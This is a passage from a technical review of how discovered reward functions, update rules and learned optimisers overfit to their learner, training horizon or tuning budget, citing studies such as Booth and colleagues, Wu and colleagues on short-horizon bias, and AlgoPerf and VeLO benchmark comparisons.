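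Ten Q-learning agents were trained with each reward function for 2,000 episodes, and the training was repeated with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. Agents were then retrained 1,000 times with selected functions. One function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its agents accumulated about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99.

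The retraining results also contain a real example of a rank swap. The table shows the midpoints of the reported 90% intervals, with the four rewards in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither:

| Reward function | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 | 98,100 | 53,800 |
| −0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05 | 87,400 | 76,700 |
| Difference | 10,700 | −22,900 |

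Each function had ranked first at one of the two learning rates in the original search. Lucky seeds in that search can't explain the swap, because all four numbers come from new runs.

Booth and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, testing the winner in one context against the top three functions from another. The winner did significantly better in 16 of them. Both exceptions involved the function that had won at a discount factor of 0.99 (the first row of the table above). At 0.8 it scored about 107,000, while the winner of the search there scored only 88,000, and at 0.5 it was slightly ahead of the winner. The searches at 0.8 and 0.5 had apparently picked functions that benefited from luck in their ten runs, as one would expect with 5,196 candidates. One reward function was therefore best, or close to it, at all three discount factors, even though separate searches produced three different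 winners.

Booth and colleagues measured how common such changes are by comparing entire rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 for the hyperparameter comparisons. At 0.12, two rankings put about 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Booth and colleagues conclude that the rankings are largely uncorrelated.

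Noise probably explains part of the low correlations. The comparison doesn't include two rankings from the same learner with different seeds. If many of the functions perform about equally well, ten runs can't rank them reliably, and even rankings from identical learners would correlate poorly. The low correlations are therefore weaker evidence of overfitting than the swaps that persisted in 1,000 new runs.

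### Rewards across algorithms

For the comparison of algorithms, Booth and colleagues used 107 reward functions that human experts had written, all of which rewarded the right behaviour at least when food and water were close together. They trained agents with PPO, A2C, a deep Q-network called DDQN, and Q-learning without a neural network, for 5,000 episodes and ten runs each. Every algorithm kept its own standard hyperparameters for all 107 functions. The rank correlations were:

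| | A2C | DDQN | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.13 |
| A2C | | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| DDQN | | | −0.06 |

With 107 functions, chance can produce correlations up to about 0.13 in either direction, and only the correlation between PPO and A2C clearly exceeds this range. Both algorithms adjust a policy directly with the help of a learned value estimate. The best reward function for both was the designer's own measure, which gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent was not hungry, so searching these functions for either algorithm would have found nothing better. But similar algorithms don't always produce similar rankings. DDQN is a version of Q-learning with neural networks, and the correlation between the two was slightly negative.

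The most extreme case was the function with rewards of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Over ten runs, DDQN agents trained on it accumulated 232,055 steps without hunger on average, while A2C agents accumulated 107. In thirty further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still significant but had shrunk by almost half, because the researchers had picked this function for having the largest difference.

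Some of the 107 functions had much larger values than others, with one ranging from −100 to 100. Since the learning rates and exploration bonuses stayed the same, part of the disagreement between algorithms may come from scale alone. Dividing such a function by 100 would be a simple test of this. If its rank then changed with PPO but not with Q-learning, the change under PPO would come from the size of the values and not from which states have the higher ones.

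### Expert reward designers

People also search for reward functions. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error. This is a small meta-loop in which a human replaces the search algorithm, and it can overfit to a learner in the same way.

Booth and colleagues observed 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, from four American research universities. Each had an hour to train the best possible agent for the hunger-and-thirst task. They could choose the reward function, one of several algorithms and its hyperparameters, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud as they worked and received $40, plus $10 for placing in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

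Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. All but one added rewards beyond the task's own measure, although each available algorithm could learn from that measure alone. The final reward functions of 25 participants made the right policy optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did so when they were in opposite corners. A common mistake was to rank the four states by how good they seemed and assign rewards in that order. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. Because this mistake is in the reward function, a stronger learning algorithm would find the wrong policy more reliably.

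To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues discarded the participants' algorithms and hyperparameters and retrained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents with standard settings on every reward function that a participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfit if an earlier function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps with at least one of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit. One of these 15 had tried a function that reached 138,092 with DDQN but submitted another that reached 1,031.

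The 68% figure probably overestimates overfitting to a learner. A difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, and averages of ten runs can vary by much more, as the retest of the most extreme function showed. A participant with four functions also had about nine chances to exceed the threshold, one for each earlier function with each algorithm. The criterion doesn't check whether the submitted function was better with the participant's own learner, so someone who merely picked a bad reward would count as having overfit. The controlled grid is stronger evidence that the effect exists, while the observation study makes it plausible that ordinary reward design is susceptible to it.

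Booth and colleagues studied only one small environment. They recommend that designers define reward twice, once as the problem to solve and once as a hyperparameter of the learner. They also note that automated methods often fix a reward before optimising the network architecture, which may work less well than searching for both together.

### A fresh agent and a finished reward

An objective can fail even when it is used to train a new copy of the learner it was discovered with. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied rewards that a neural network learns from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. An agent called the sampler trains on the reward as it is being learned and produces new behaviour to compare. Researchers usually report how well the sampler does. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and trained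 a second agent, the relearner, on it from scratch. They generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could score both agents on it.

In HalfCheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of eight million steps, but always used 2,000 comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. With more training, the samplers got better but the relearners got worse, so choosing a setting by sampler performance alone would have selected the least useful rewards.

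The relearner used the same algorithm and hyperparameters as the sampler, so a mismatch between algorithms can't explain the failure. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons caused it. A sampler with a lot of training behaves well most of the time, so the reward network is trained on few examples of bad or mediocre behaviour. A new agent starts with such behaviour and gets poor guidance. MetaGenRL's designers suspected something similar on LunarLander, where an objective adjusted to experienced agents became worse at training new ones.

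Their second experiment changed the learner. In a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms, the agent earned reward by staying in one of them. The sampler learned by trial and error, whereas the relearner used a solver to compute its policy directly from the learned reward. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with a return close to zero. The network had wrongly assigned high rewards to places the sampler rarely visited, and the solver found them. Averaging five reward networks reduced these errors, and all relearners then did at least as well as their samplers. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so it did not indicate that the averaged reward was safer.

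In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, however, more sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners. These rewards also came from fitting preferences, not from a meta-loop that scores complete training runs. A meta-loop that starts every inner loop with a new agent already includes the fresh-agent test in its score, but one that adjusts its objective while the same agents continue to learn needs a separate test.

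### Update rules and other architectures

Metz and colleagues varied the learner during their search. Each inner loop used a randomly chosen network with two to five layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. In the formula for $\hat{J}$, this means averaging over several learners $A$ instead of using one fixed $A_0$. They then applied the finished rule to networks with up to 11 layers and up to 10,000 units per layer, far outside the search range. The rule still worked, and wider networks used their extra capacity.

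The search had also used only one activation function, ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Metz and colleagues replaced it with functions not used in the search and tested the networks on small images of handwritten digits. With two functions similar to ReLU, performance dropped little or not at all. The hardest case was a step function, which has no useful gradient and is therefore difficult to use with ordinary gradient-based training. The learned rule doesn't need that gradient, and it reached twice the performance of a randomly initialised network.

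The form of the rule probably helped as much as searching over varied networks. The same small network computes the signal for every unit from information available at that unit, so the rule applies to a network of any size. The networks also normalise the activity of each layer, and the rule limits the size of its updates. Both would counteract the growth in $\Delta z$ with width described above. Metz and colleagues did not repeat the search with a single architecture, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

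These tests show that the rule still works, but not that it keeps its advantage over hand-designed methods. The test on unseen activation functions compared the rule with random initialisation, which almost any sensible training method should beat. Finding a meta-generalisation gap would require training the same large networks with a tuned hand-designed method too. All the networks were fully connected, so the results don't extend to convolutional ones.

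Oh and colleagues report that the DiscoRL rule generalises to agents with many more parameters and much more data than the agents used for discovery. This matters because discovery takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to run it with small agents. But a larger network with more data usually does better under any reasonable rule. A high score therefore shows only that the rule still works at that size. Testing for overfitting requires checking whether the rule's lead over a baseline of equal size has changed.

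Experiments with Dreamer, a hand-designed algorithm, suggest a way to test this. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes training Dreamer with six network sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and with several replay ratios, which determine how many updates the agent makes for a given amount of experience. The hyperparameters were the same in every run. Larger networks scored higher and needed less data. Testing a discovered rule and Dreamer at all six sizes would show how the rule's lead changes with network size, which is more informative than a single test at the largest size.

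Jaswal and colleagues did not test their rewards on unseen learners. They prompted the language model for functions that would allow a PPO agent to learn the task, so the intended learner was clear. They also kept the algorithm, architecture and hyperparameters fixed in all experiments to isolate the effect of the reward and observations, which is the right design for comparing candidates with each other. But a user with another algorithm can't infer from the final scores how well the rewards would work. Even PPO with a larger network would be a new condition, because the robot arm's policy network had only four layers of 32 units.

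### Whether to retune

Changing the learner often makes the old hyperparameters unsuitable. If performance drops, the objective may be at fault, or the learning rate may be wrong for the new network. Some algorithms are more sensitive to hyperparameters than others. In *Benchmarking reinforcement learning algorithms for autonomous mechanical thrombectomy*, four algorithms learned to steer instruments through simulated blood vessels. Tuning raised PPO's success rate from 70% to 84% and SAC's from 66% to 70%, while the other two gained nothing. Tuning therefore widened PPO's lead over SAC from 4 points with default settings to 14 points, with no change to the objective.

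The argument for retuning is that users do it anyway. A loss that needs half the usual learning rate in a wide network is a minor inconvenience, and it would be misleading to reject it as overfit. On the other hand, one reason to want a general objective is to avoid tuning, and each attempt costs a full training run. With enough attempts, tuning can also hide a real weakness. The two conditions answer different questions, so researchers should report both. In another invented example, the same number of tuning attempts went to each objective:

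| | Original learner | New learner, old settings | New learner, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered objective | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Tuned baseline | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Advantage | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.06 |

The gap is 0.27 with the old settings and 0.04 after retuning. The objective depends heavily on its hyperparameters, but keeps most of its advantage for someone able to tune them. Reporting only the middle column would make the objective look useless, while reporting only the last would hide how fragile it is.

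Retuning can also undo the change under test. In Booth and colleagues' rank swap, both reward functions do better with a learning rate of 0.05 than with 0.25. A user who could choose the rate would pick 0.05 for each, and the first function would win. The swap is real, but it matters only to someone who has to use 0.25. The same problem arises when a test of a larger network also tunes network size. The tuning rule must therefore leave the property under test unchanged.

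### How different the new learner may be

A failure isn't evidence of overfitting if the objective can't be applied to the learner at all. For example, a loss that takes action probabilities as input can't train a learner that produces only value estimates. A learner may also fail because it is too weak for the task. Booth and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every learner in the comparison tries to maximise expected return and is generally capable of it. The baseline row of the grid provides a check. If the new learner succeeds with the baseline but fails with the discovered objective, it is capable enough, and the failure comes from pairing it with that objective.

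That failure counts as overfitting only if the learner falls within the range the designer named beforehand. For example, the simulated bird's bonus for neglected actions compensated for its planner's lack of memory. If the bonus fails to help a planner with a memory, it has overfit if the designer presented it as a reward for foraging agents in general, but not if the designer offered it only for planners without a memory.

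A narrow claim is easy to support but soon goes out of date, because people replace networks and optimisers far more often than they replace the task. A designer could instead run the search with several learners, as Metz and colleagues did, and hold out at least one kind of learner. The held-out learner should differ from the others in the way that future learners probably will. For a reward discovered with a small PPO agent, a larger PPO agent would be a near test, and an algorithm that learns action values would be a far one. The two results belong in separate columns, as with environments.

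## Experiments with longer and shorter training

Users often train with a discovered objective for much longer than the inner loops used to find it. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, the best reward changed with the training horizon. Longer training can also reverse the ranking of two update rules with exactly the same goal.

### Why searches use short inner loops

One reason is cost. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes a search for update rules in randomly generated games, with inner loops of 100,000 to one million environment steps, compared with 20 to 200 million for DiscoRL. The designers chose short loops mainly to save money and did not establish that their agents had stopped improving by the end. Shorter loops were the most common, so the average was about 253,000 steps. The 182 million steps used to train agents were enough for roughly 700 loops, but would have been enough for only nine at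 20 million steps each.

The other reason applies to searches that use gradients. Such a search would have to trace the effect of a small change to the rule through every update to see how it alters the trained agent. If each update multiplies the effect by 1.1, it is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 updates, while at 0.9 it nearly vanishes. Memory use also grows with every update traced. These searches therefore cut training into short windows and ignore any effect beyond the window. LPG's search covers 20 steps at a time, as Goldie and colleagues point out. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) used windows of only four updates to discover an optimiser for reinforcement learning agents.

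A short window can come from any stage of training. Lan and colleagues trained several agents in parallel and restarted them at staggered times, so that the search always included agents at early, middle and late stages. This raised the mean return from 5,038 to 6,421 on the simulated robot Ant and from 6,557 to 8,440 on Humanoid. But even a window late in training doesn't capture benefits that appear more than four updates after a change.

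Some methods remove this bias. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) updated a learned optimiser every 50 steps with a method that keeps track of earlier changes to the rule, so that cutting the run into windows does not bias the estimate. The inner loops were still short. Their lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 100 and 2,000 steps, so half ended before step 450 and only 23% went beyond step 1,000. Every loop started from a new network, so the search covered far more of the beginning of training than of the end. *Celo2* also scored each optimiser by its average loss over the loop, which rewards fast early progress at any loop length.

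### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that short inner loops favour learning rates that are too small for long training. They explain this "short-horizon bias" with a noisy quadratic loss. In each direction, the learner tries to move a weight $\theta$ to its optimum at zero, but at every step it sees only a noisy target $c_t$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With curvature $h$ and learning rate $\alpha$, gradient descent gives

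$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha h(\theta_t - c_t).$$

The mean $m_t$ and variance $V_t$ of the weight therefore follow

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)\,m_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = (1-\alpha h)^2\,V_t + (\alpha h\sigma)^2,$$

and the expected loss is $\tfrac12 h(m_t^2 + V_t)$, summed over the directions. This leaves out a constant noise term that is the same for every learning rate.

Take one steep direction and one shallow one. The steep direction has $h=1$ and $\sigma=1$, and the weight starts at its optimum, so $m_0=V_0=0$. The shallow direction has $h=0.01$ and no noise, and the weight starts at a distance of 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the steep variance is 0.25 after one step and 0.3125 after two, and it soon settles at one third. The shallow distance shrinks by 0.5% per step. Repeating the recursion gives these losses:

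| Learning rate | Steps | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.008 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.167 | 0.452 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.184 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.17 |

A search that tests each learning rate for ten steps picks 0.05 over 0.5, because the smaller rate causes less random movement in the steep direction and the larger rate has had little time to make progress in the shallow one. The larger rate overtakes the smaller at about step 43 and is better after 1,000 steps.

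The two losses cross again at about step 1,180. By then the smaller rate has covered only about 45% of the distance in the shallow direction, but random movement in the steep direction keeps the larger rate's loss from falling below 0.17. A long run should therefore start with a large rate and then reduce it. Using 0.5 for 950 steps and 0.05 for the last 50 gives a loss of 0.014, less than a tenth of the loss from either rate alone after 1,000 steps.

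Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a quadratic with 1,000 directions. They compared ways to set the learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. Choosing the best values for the next step, at each step, gave a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best constant values gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 gave 4.25. When they removed the noise, the one-step choices were as good as the optimised schedule. The bias requires noise and directions with different curvatures, and most neural network training has both.

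They then fitted learning-rate schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The schedules fitted to short horizons generally did better at first and then fell behind. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high under the 100-step schedule as under the 20,000-step schedule. The difference in classification errors was smaller, though the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

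Wu and colleagues also noticed that a poor search sometimes got stuck at settings that happened to work well in long runs. A better search would have found the small learning rates that score best on the short test but do worse in long runs, which is a meta-level Goodhart effect.

### Update rules that receive the remaining time

If the best update depends on how much training is left, the rule can take the agent's progress through training as an input. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) does this for LPG and LPO. The modified LPG, called TA-LPG, receives $n/N$ and $\log N$ as additional inputs, where $n$ is the number of environment steps the agent has taken and $N$ is the total planned. TA-LPO receives only $n/N$, because its search used a single value of $N$.

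They discovered TA-LPG in random grid worlds with varying horizons, using a search like the one behind LPO. The search needed only the agent's return at the end of training, so it could score complete runs. They discovered the ordinary LPG in the same way for comparison, and tested both rules over a range of horizons in held-out grid worlds and in Minigrid, another suite of grid worlds. The results are averages over five searches and 128 test seeds.

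TA-LPG had the higher final return at every horizon. On a task with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. On a task with dense rewards, it kept improving with longer training after LPG had levelled off. Adding a conventional learning-rate schedule to LPG made no significant difference. The experiments included only one type of schedule, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

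Agents with a longer horizon explored for longer. At any given step, they were typically behind agents with a shorter horizon and overtook them only later. A user who plans a long run and stops it early will therefore probably get a worse agent than one who planned a short run. Because LPG's updates don't depend on $N$, one long run is enough to measure its return at every shorter horizon, whereas TA-LPG needs separate runs for each horizon.

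When Jackson and colleagues searched for TA-LPG with gradients through short windows instead, the resulting rule had lower returns at every horizon and did not adapt to the horizon. It received the same time inputs, but the search did not measure the long-term benefit of using them.

TA-LPO was discovered on a simplified version of Space Invaders with ten million steps per run. With three seeds, it outperformed LPO and PPO on a wide range of tasks, including simulated robot tasks with 50 million training steps. The environment changed along with the training length, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of longer training. TA-LPO receives only the fraction of training completed, so its schedule also stretches with the run. On many tasks it overtook PPO only near the end, so a shorter test, or one that stopped TA-LPO early, would have favoured PPO.

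### Learned optimisers in runs of 50,000 steps

More recent tests of long horizons come from supervised learning. Moudgil and colleagues discovered their optimiser, Celo2, on four tasks with 8 × 8 images. They used it to train a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest inner loop of the search. Celo2 remained stable and outperformed both AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser, and VeLO, a learned optimiser whose search had used runs of 200,000 steps. With all three optimisers, the model began to overfit at a test accuracy of around 66%, after which a lower training loss did not mean a better model.

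Celo2 did not have to learn a schedule, however. It determines the direction of each update, while the user sets the step size and its decay. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates each for Celo2 and AdamW and stretched the same kind of decay over the whole run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that update directions learned in short runs can work in long ones, but not that learned schedules can. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the failure of Celo2's predecessor on large tasks to the schedule it had learned along with the update rule, and in Wu and colleagues' examples, short tests led to the wrong schedule.

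Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed the search so that it covered later stages of training. Their method, ELO, saves the network at the point in each inner loop where its loss is lowest, and often starts the next loop from there. At first, the learned optimiser also imitates a hand-designed one. Huang and colleagues applied ELO to Celo2 and to an older design, small_fc, again using tiny images for the search. They then trained two networks on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table shows the best validation accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds:

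| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| small_fc | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |

Without ELO, small_fc was about 10 points behind AdamW on ResNet-50 and 42 points behind on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Both networks trained for the same number of steps, so the long horizon alone can't explain the 42-point gap. Isolating the effect of the horizon would require training the same network on the same data for different numbers of steps, such as 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000.

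The improvement from ELO isn't entirely due to the horizon. In a separate test on a small language model, imitation alone helped substantially, while restarting from saved networks without imitation made the search unstable and produced a poor optimiser. Combining the two worked best, and the lead over imitation alone grew in the later steps, which is consistent with restarts improving late training. Huang and colleagues chose how often to restart partly by the validation loss of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and training that model is also one of their reported test tasks, so the ImageNet results are cleaner evidence than the GPT-2 result.

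### How to test an objective at other horizons

*GREMLIN*'s evaluation measures agents after 500,000 steps, which lies within the range of its discovery horizons, and after four million, which is four times the longest. A fuller test would work as follows:

1. Choose at least three horizons, for example a quarter of the discovery horizon, the discovery horizon itself and four times as long. If users will train for 20 times as long, include that too. State whether the horizon counts updates or environment steps, because collecting more experience per update changes one without the other.

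2. Keep the environments and the learner the same at all horizons, and use fresh seeds.

3. Rescale every schedule to the new horizon, for the discovered objective and the baseline alike. If a learning rate reaches zero at the discovery horizon, training four times as long without rescaling adds nothing, and the objective will wrongly appear to have stopped working. A time-aware rule also needs the correct value of $N$.

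4. Apply the same tuning rule to both sides at each horizon. A baseline with a learning rate tuned in short runs has a short-horizon bias of its own.

5. Report whole learning curves, including individual seeds, and mark where the discovered objective and the baseline change places.

Full training curves also reveal late collapse. Lan and colleagues meta-trained STAR, an earlier learned optimiser design, on Humanoid and then tested it on the same task. The agents' performance was unstable and crashed at the end of training. A score based on the highest return during training, such as the one Sygkounas and colleagues used, would not have shown this. Reporting each run's final return next to its peak would show how often it happens, whereas in an average curve a few collapsed runs can look like a slight general decline.

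### When the baseline catches up

An advantage can shrink with longer training even if the discovered objective works perfectly well. In this invented example, two discovered rules have the same score at the discovery horizon:

| | Discovery horizon | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rule B | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Tuned baseline | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Rule A's lead falls from 0.10 to 0.02 because the baseline catches up. Rule A's agents still benefit from longer training, and they may reach any given score sooner than the baseline's. Rule B fails to extrapolate, since its agents perform worse at the end of training than they did a quarter of the way through. The meta-generalisation gap, calculated across horizons, is positive for both rules (0.08 and 0.33), so the gap alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

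For a rule like A, the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score is more informative than the final lead. For example, Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. Such a reduction would still save money on compute even if both methods would eventually reach the same loss.

A rule whose agents stay at 0.80 is harder to judge. The baseline reaches 0.88, so a higher score is possible, but the agents may have settled on a poor policy early, or the rule may no longer produce useful updates. The designer can copy the agents at the discovery horizon, then continue training some copies with the discovered rule and others with the baseline. If only the copies trained with the baseline improve, the problem is the rule's late updates. If neither group improves, the problem probably arose earlier in training, and a longer run under either rule won't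 fix it.

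## Comparisons with hand-designed objectives under equal tuning

A discovered objective can appear to outperform a hand-designed one solely because it received more search or tuning (baseline tuning asymmetry). An advantage over an untuned baseline is therefore weak evidence that the discovered objective is better.

A meta-loop that scores hundreds of candidate objectives on Ant also tunes their constants for Ant, such as the strength of an exploration bonus or the overall scale of the loss. If the winner then beats PPO at its published settings, which were chosen for other tasks, PPO with better constants might do just as well. In that case, the search has found good settings rather than a better objective.

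The meta-generalisation gap doesn't show whether the baseline was under-tuned. If a discovered objective scores 0.72 on meta-training and 0.60 on meta-test, and an untuned baseline scores 0.62 and 0.50, the objective's advantage is 0.10 on both, so the gap is zero. Tuning might raise the baseline to 0.72 and 0.61, which would eliminate the advantage but increase the gap to only 0.01.

### Discovery, tuning and evaluation budgets

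The resources used to discover an objective include those used in failed searches. For VeLO, the learned optimiser mentioned in the previous section, the total was over 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month on one of Google's AI chips). Its designers did this work once, and anyone can now use the result.

The tuning budget covers the runs a user does on each new task to find suitable settings, for example by trying five learning rates. Evaluation runs come after tuning and measure how well the chosen settings work. More evaluation runs make the estimate more precise but don't improve either method. Reporting only the total number of runs can hide unequal tuning between the methods, because 25 runs could mean 25 settings with one seed each or one setting with 25 seeds.

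### How the winner depends on the number of trials

Suppose a user tries $k$ random settings and keeps the best. The theory section's formula for the luckiest of $C$ equally good candidates gives the expected best score if $k$ replaces $C$ and the scores of random settings replace the errors. Unlike those candidates, the settings differ in quality, so much of the increase in the expected best score with $k$ is real improvement.

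In a hypothetical example, the discovered objective scores between 0.70 and 0.76 depending on its settings, and the baseline scores between 0.40 and 0.80. All values in each range are equally likely.

| Trials for each side | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered objective | 0.730 | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Baseline | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.781 |
| Advantage | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.017 | −0.002 | −0.024 |

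The discovered objective performs better when each objective gets up to seven tuning trials, and the baseline performs better from eight trials onward. A researcher who gave the discovered objective 20 trials and the baseline only one trial would report an advantage of 0.157 for the discovered objective.

The curve also depends on the range of settings. If the researcher widened the baseline's search space so that its scores ran from 0.20 to 0.80, the baseline would need 13 trials to overtake the discovered objective. Giving both sides the same number of trials is therefore unfair if one side has a carefully chosen range and the other's range includes many values that perform badly.

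To estimate the curve, a researcher can run $n$ random settings once and sort their scores from $v_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $v_{(n)}$. The average best score over all subsets of size $k$ is

$$\hat{M}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, v_{(i)}.$$

Lucky seeds inflate this average. The researcher can remove the inflation by retraining every setting with a fresh seed, ranking the settings by their original scores, and computing the average from the new scores.

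### AlgoPerf's tuning rules

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that fixes the tuning rules before anyone submits a method. Each task consists of a dataset, a network and a target score, and the method that reaches the target fastest wins. Submissions can't contain task-specific settings, apart from the batch size.

Under the "external tuning" rules, the submitter provides one search space for all tasks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition, in which the organisers drew five settings from this space for each task and kept the fastest. They repeated this procedure five times and took the median, so each task required 25 runs, but the tuning budget was five trials. Under the "self-tuning" rules, a submission gets one run, and any time it spends trying out settings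 counts as training time.

The organisers prepared a separate baseline for each ruleset. They also tested methods on variants of the tasks, such as one with a different activation function, and a method that failed on a variant lost its score on the original task. Scoring one submission under the external rules took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

Distributed Shampoo, which won under the external tuning rules, trained about 28% faster than its baseline on average. Schedule-Free AdamW, which won under the self-tuning rules, was about 8% faster than its baseline. Both are hand-designed. Kasimbeg and colleagues also scored Schedule-Free AdamW under the external tuning rules, where it would have come eighth, so the ranking depends on how much tuning the rules allow.

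*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports new self-tuning results for 13 submissions, each using one configuration across nine tasks. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first and reached the target on six tasks. A submission of AdEMAMix, a newer optimiser, came second with settings that made it practically identical to AdamW. AdamW, a hand-designed method from years earlier, thus beat most of its successors because someone had chosen its constants well.

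Even under fixed tuning rules, the choice of target can change the ranking, so the target must be chosen sensibly. Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, rose from sixth place to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier. It had narrowly missed many of the original targets, and each miss counted as a failure.

### VeLO and its re-evaluation

VeLO's designers presented it as an optimiser without hyperparameters and reported that it trained at least four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on half of the tasks in their own test suite. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested it on four AlgoPerf tasks against five hand-designed optimisers with default settings.

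They used AlgoPerf's scoring, in which a method that is fastest on every task gets 1. Their targets came from the methods' own results, with separate targets for the training data and for validation data. The table shows the scores of VeLO and the two strongest hand-designed optimisers:

| | Training target, limited time | Validation target, limited time | Validation target, limited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
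| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VeLO clearly lost to an untuned Adam on the training targets. This is strong evidence against the claim that VeLO trains faster, because tuning could only have helped Adam. VeLO did best on the validation targets under a time limit. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several tasks reward methods that fit the training data less closely, which may explain this result. Even so, VeLO would still benefit someone who cares about performance on new data.

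The validation result is less secure because the baselines were untuned. On ImageNet, VeLO reached 72.9% accuracy within the time limit, and the best untuned baseline reached 71.4%. A configuration labelled "HPO" in the detailed results, presumably a hand-designed optimiser after hyperparameter optimisation, reached 77.5%. On this task at least, tuning seems to matter more than the choice between VeLO and an untuned optimiser.

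Like the time-aware rules in the previous section, VeLO also requires the planned number of steps as an input, which Rezk and colleagues call a critical hyperparameter. With the true number, VeLO reached the training target on a molecular graph task but not on an advertising task, and with 75% of that number the results reversed. The objection is only partly convincing, since a user normally knows how long training will last and can enter that number. But if a researcher tries several values on each test task and reports the best result, VeLO is no longer free of tuning.

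### Lion and other optimisers in pretraining

Lion is an optimiser discovered through automated program search, and its designers reported that it outperformed Adam on a wide range of tasks. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared 11 optimisers for training language models, including Lion. They suspected that many claims of large speedups over AdamW came from poorly tuned baselines. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser compared against the original recipe could therefore appear up to twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

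Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser as follows:

1. They started from settings similar to those in the paper that proposed the optimiser.
2. They varied one hyperparameter at a time over a grid and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003.
3. They continued until no single change helped.
4. They did this in six combinations of model size and amount of data, then retuned only the sensitive hyperparameters in further combinations.
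5. For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones.

This procedure tunes each optimiser equally thoroughly, though not necessarily with the same number of trials, because some have more hyperparameters than others. The speedup is the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needs.

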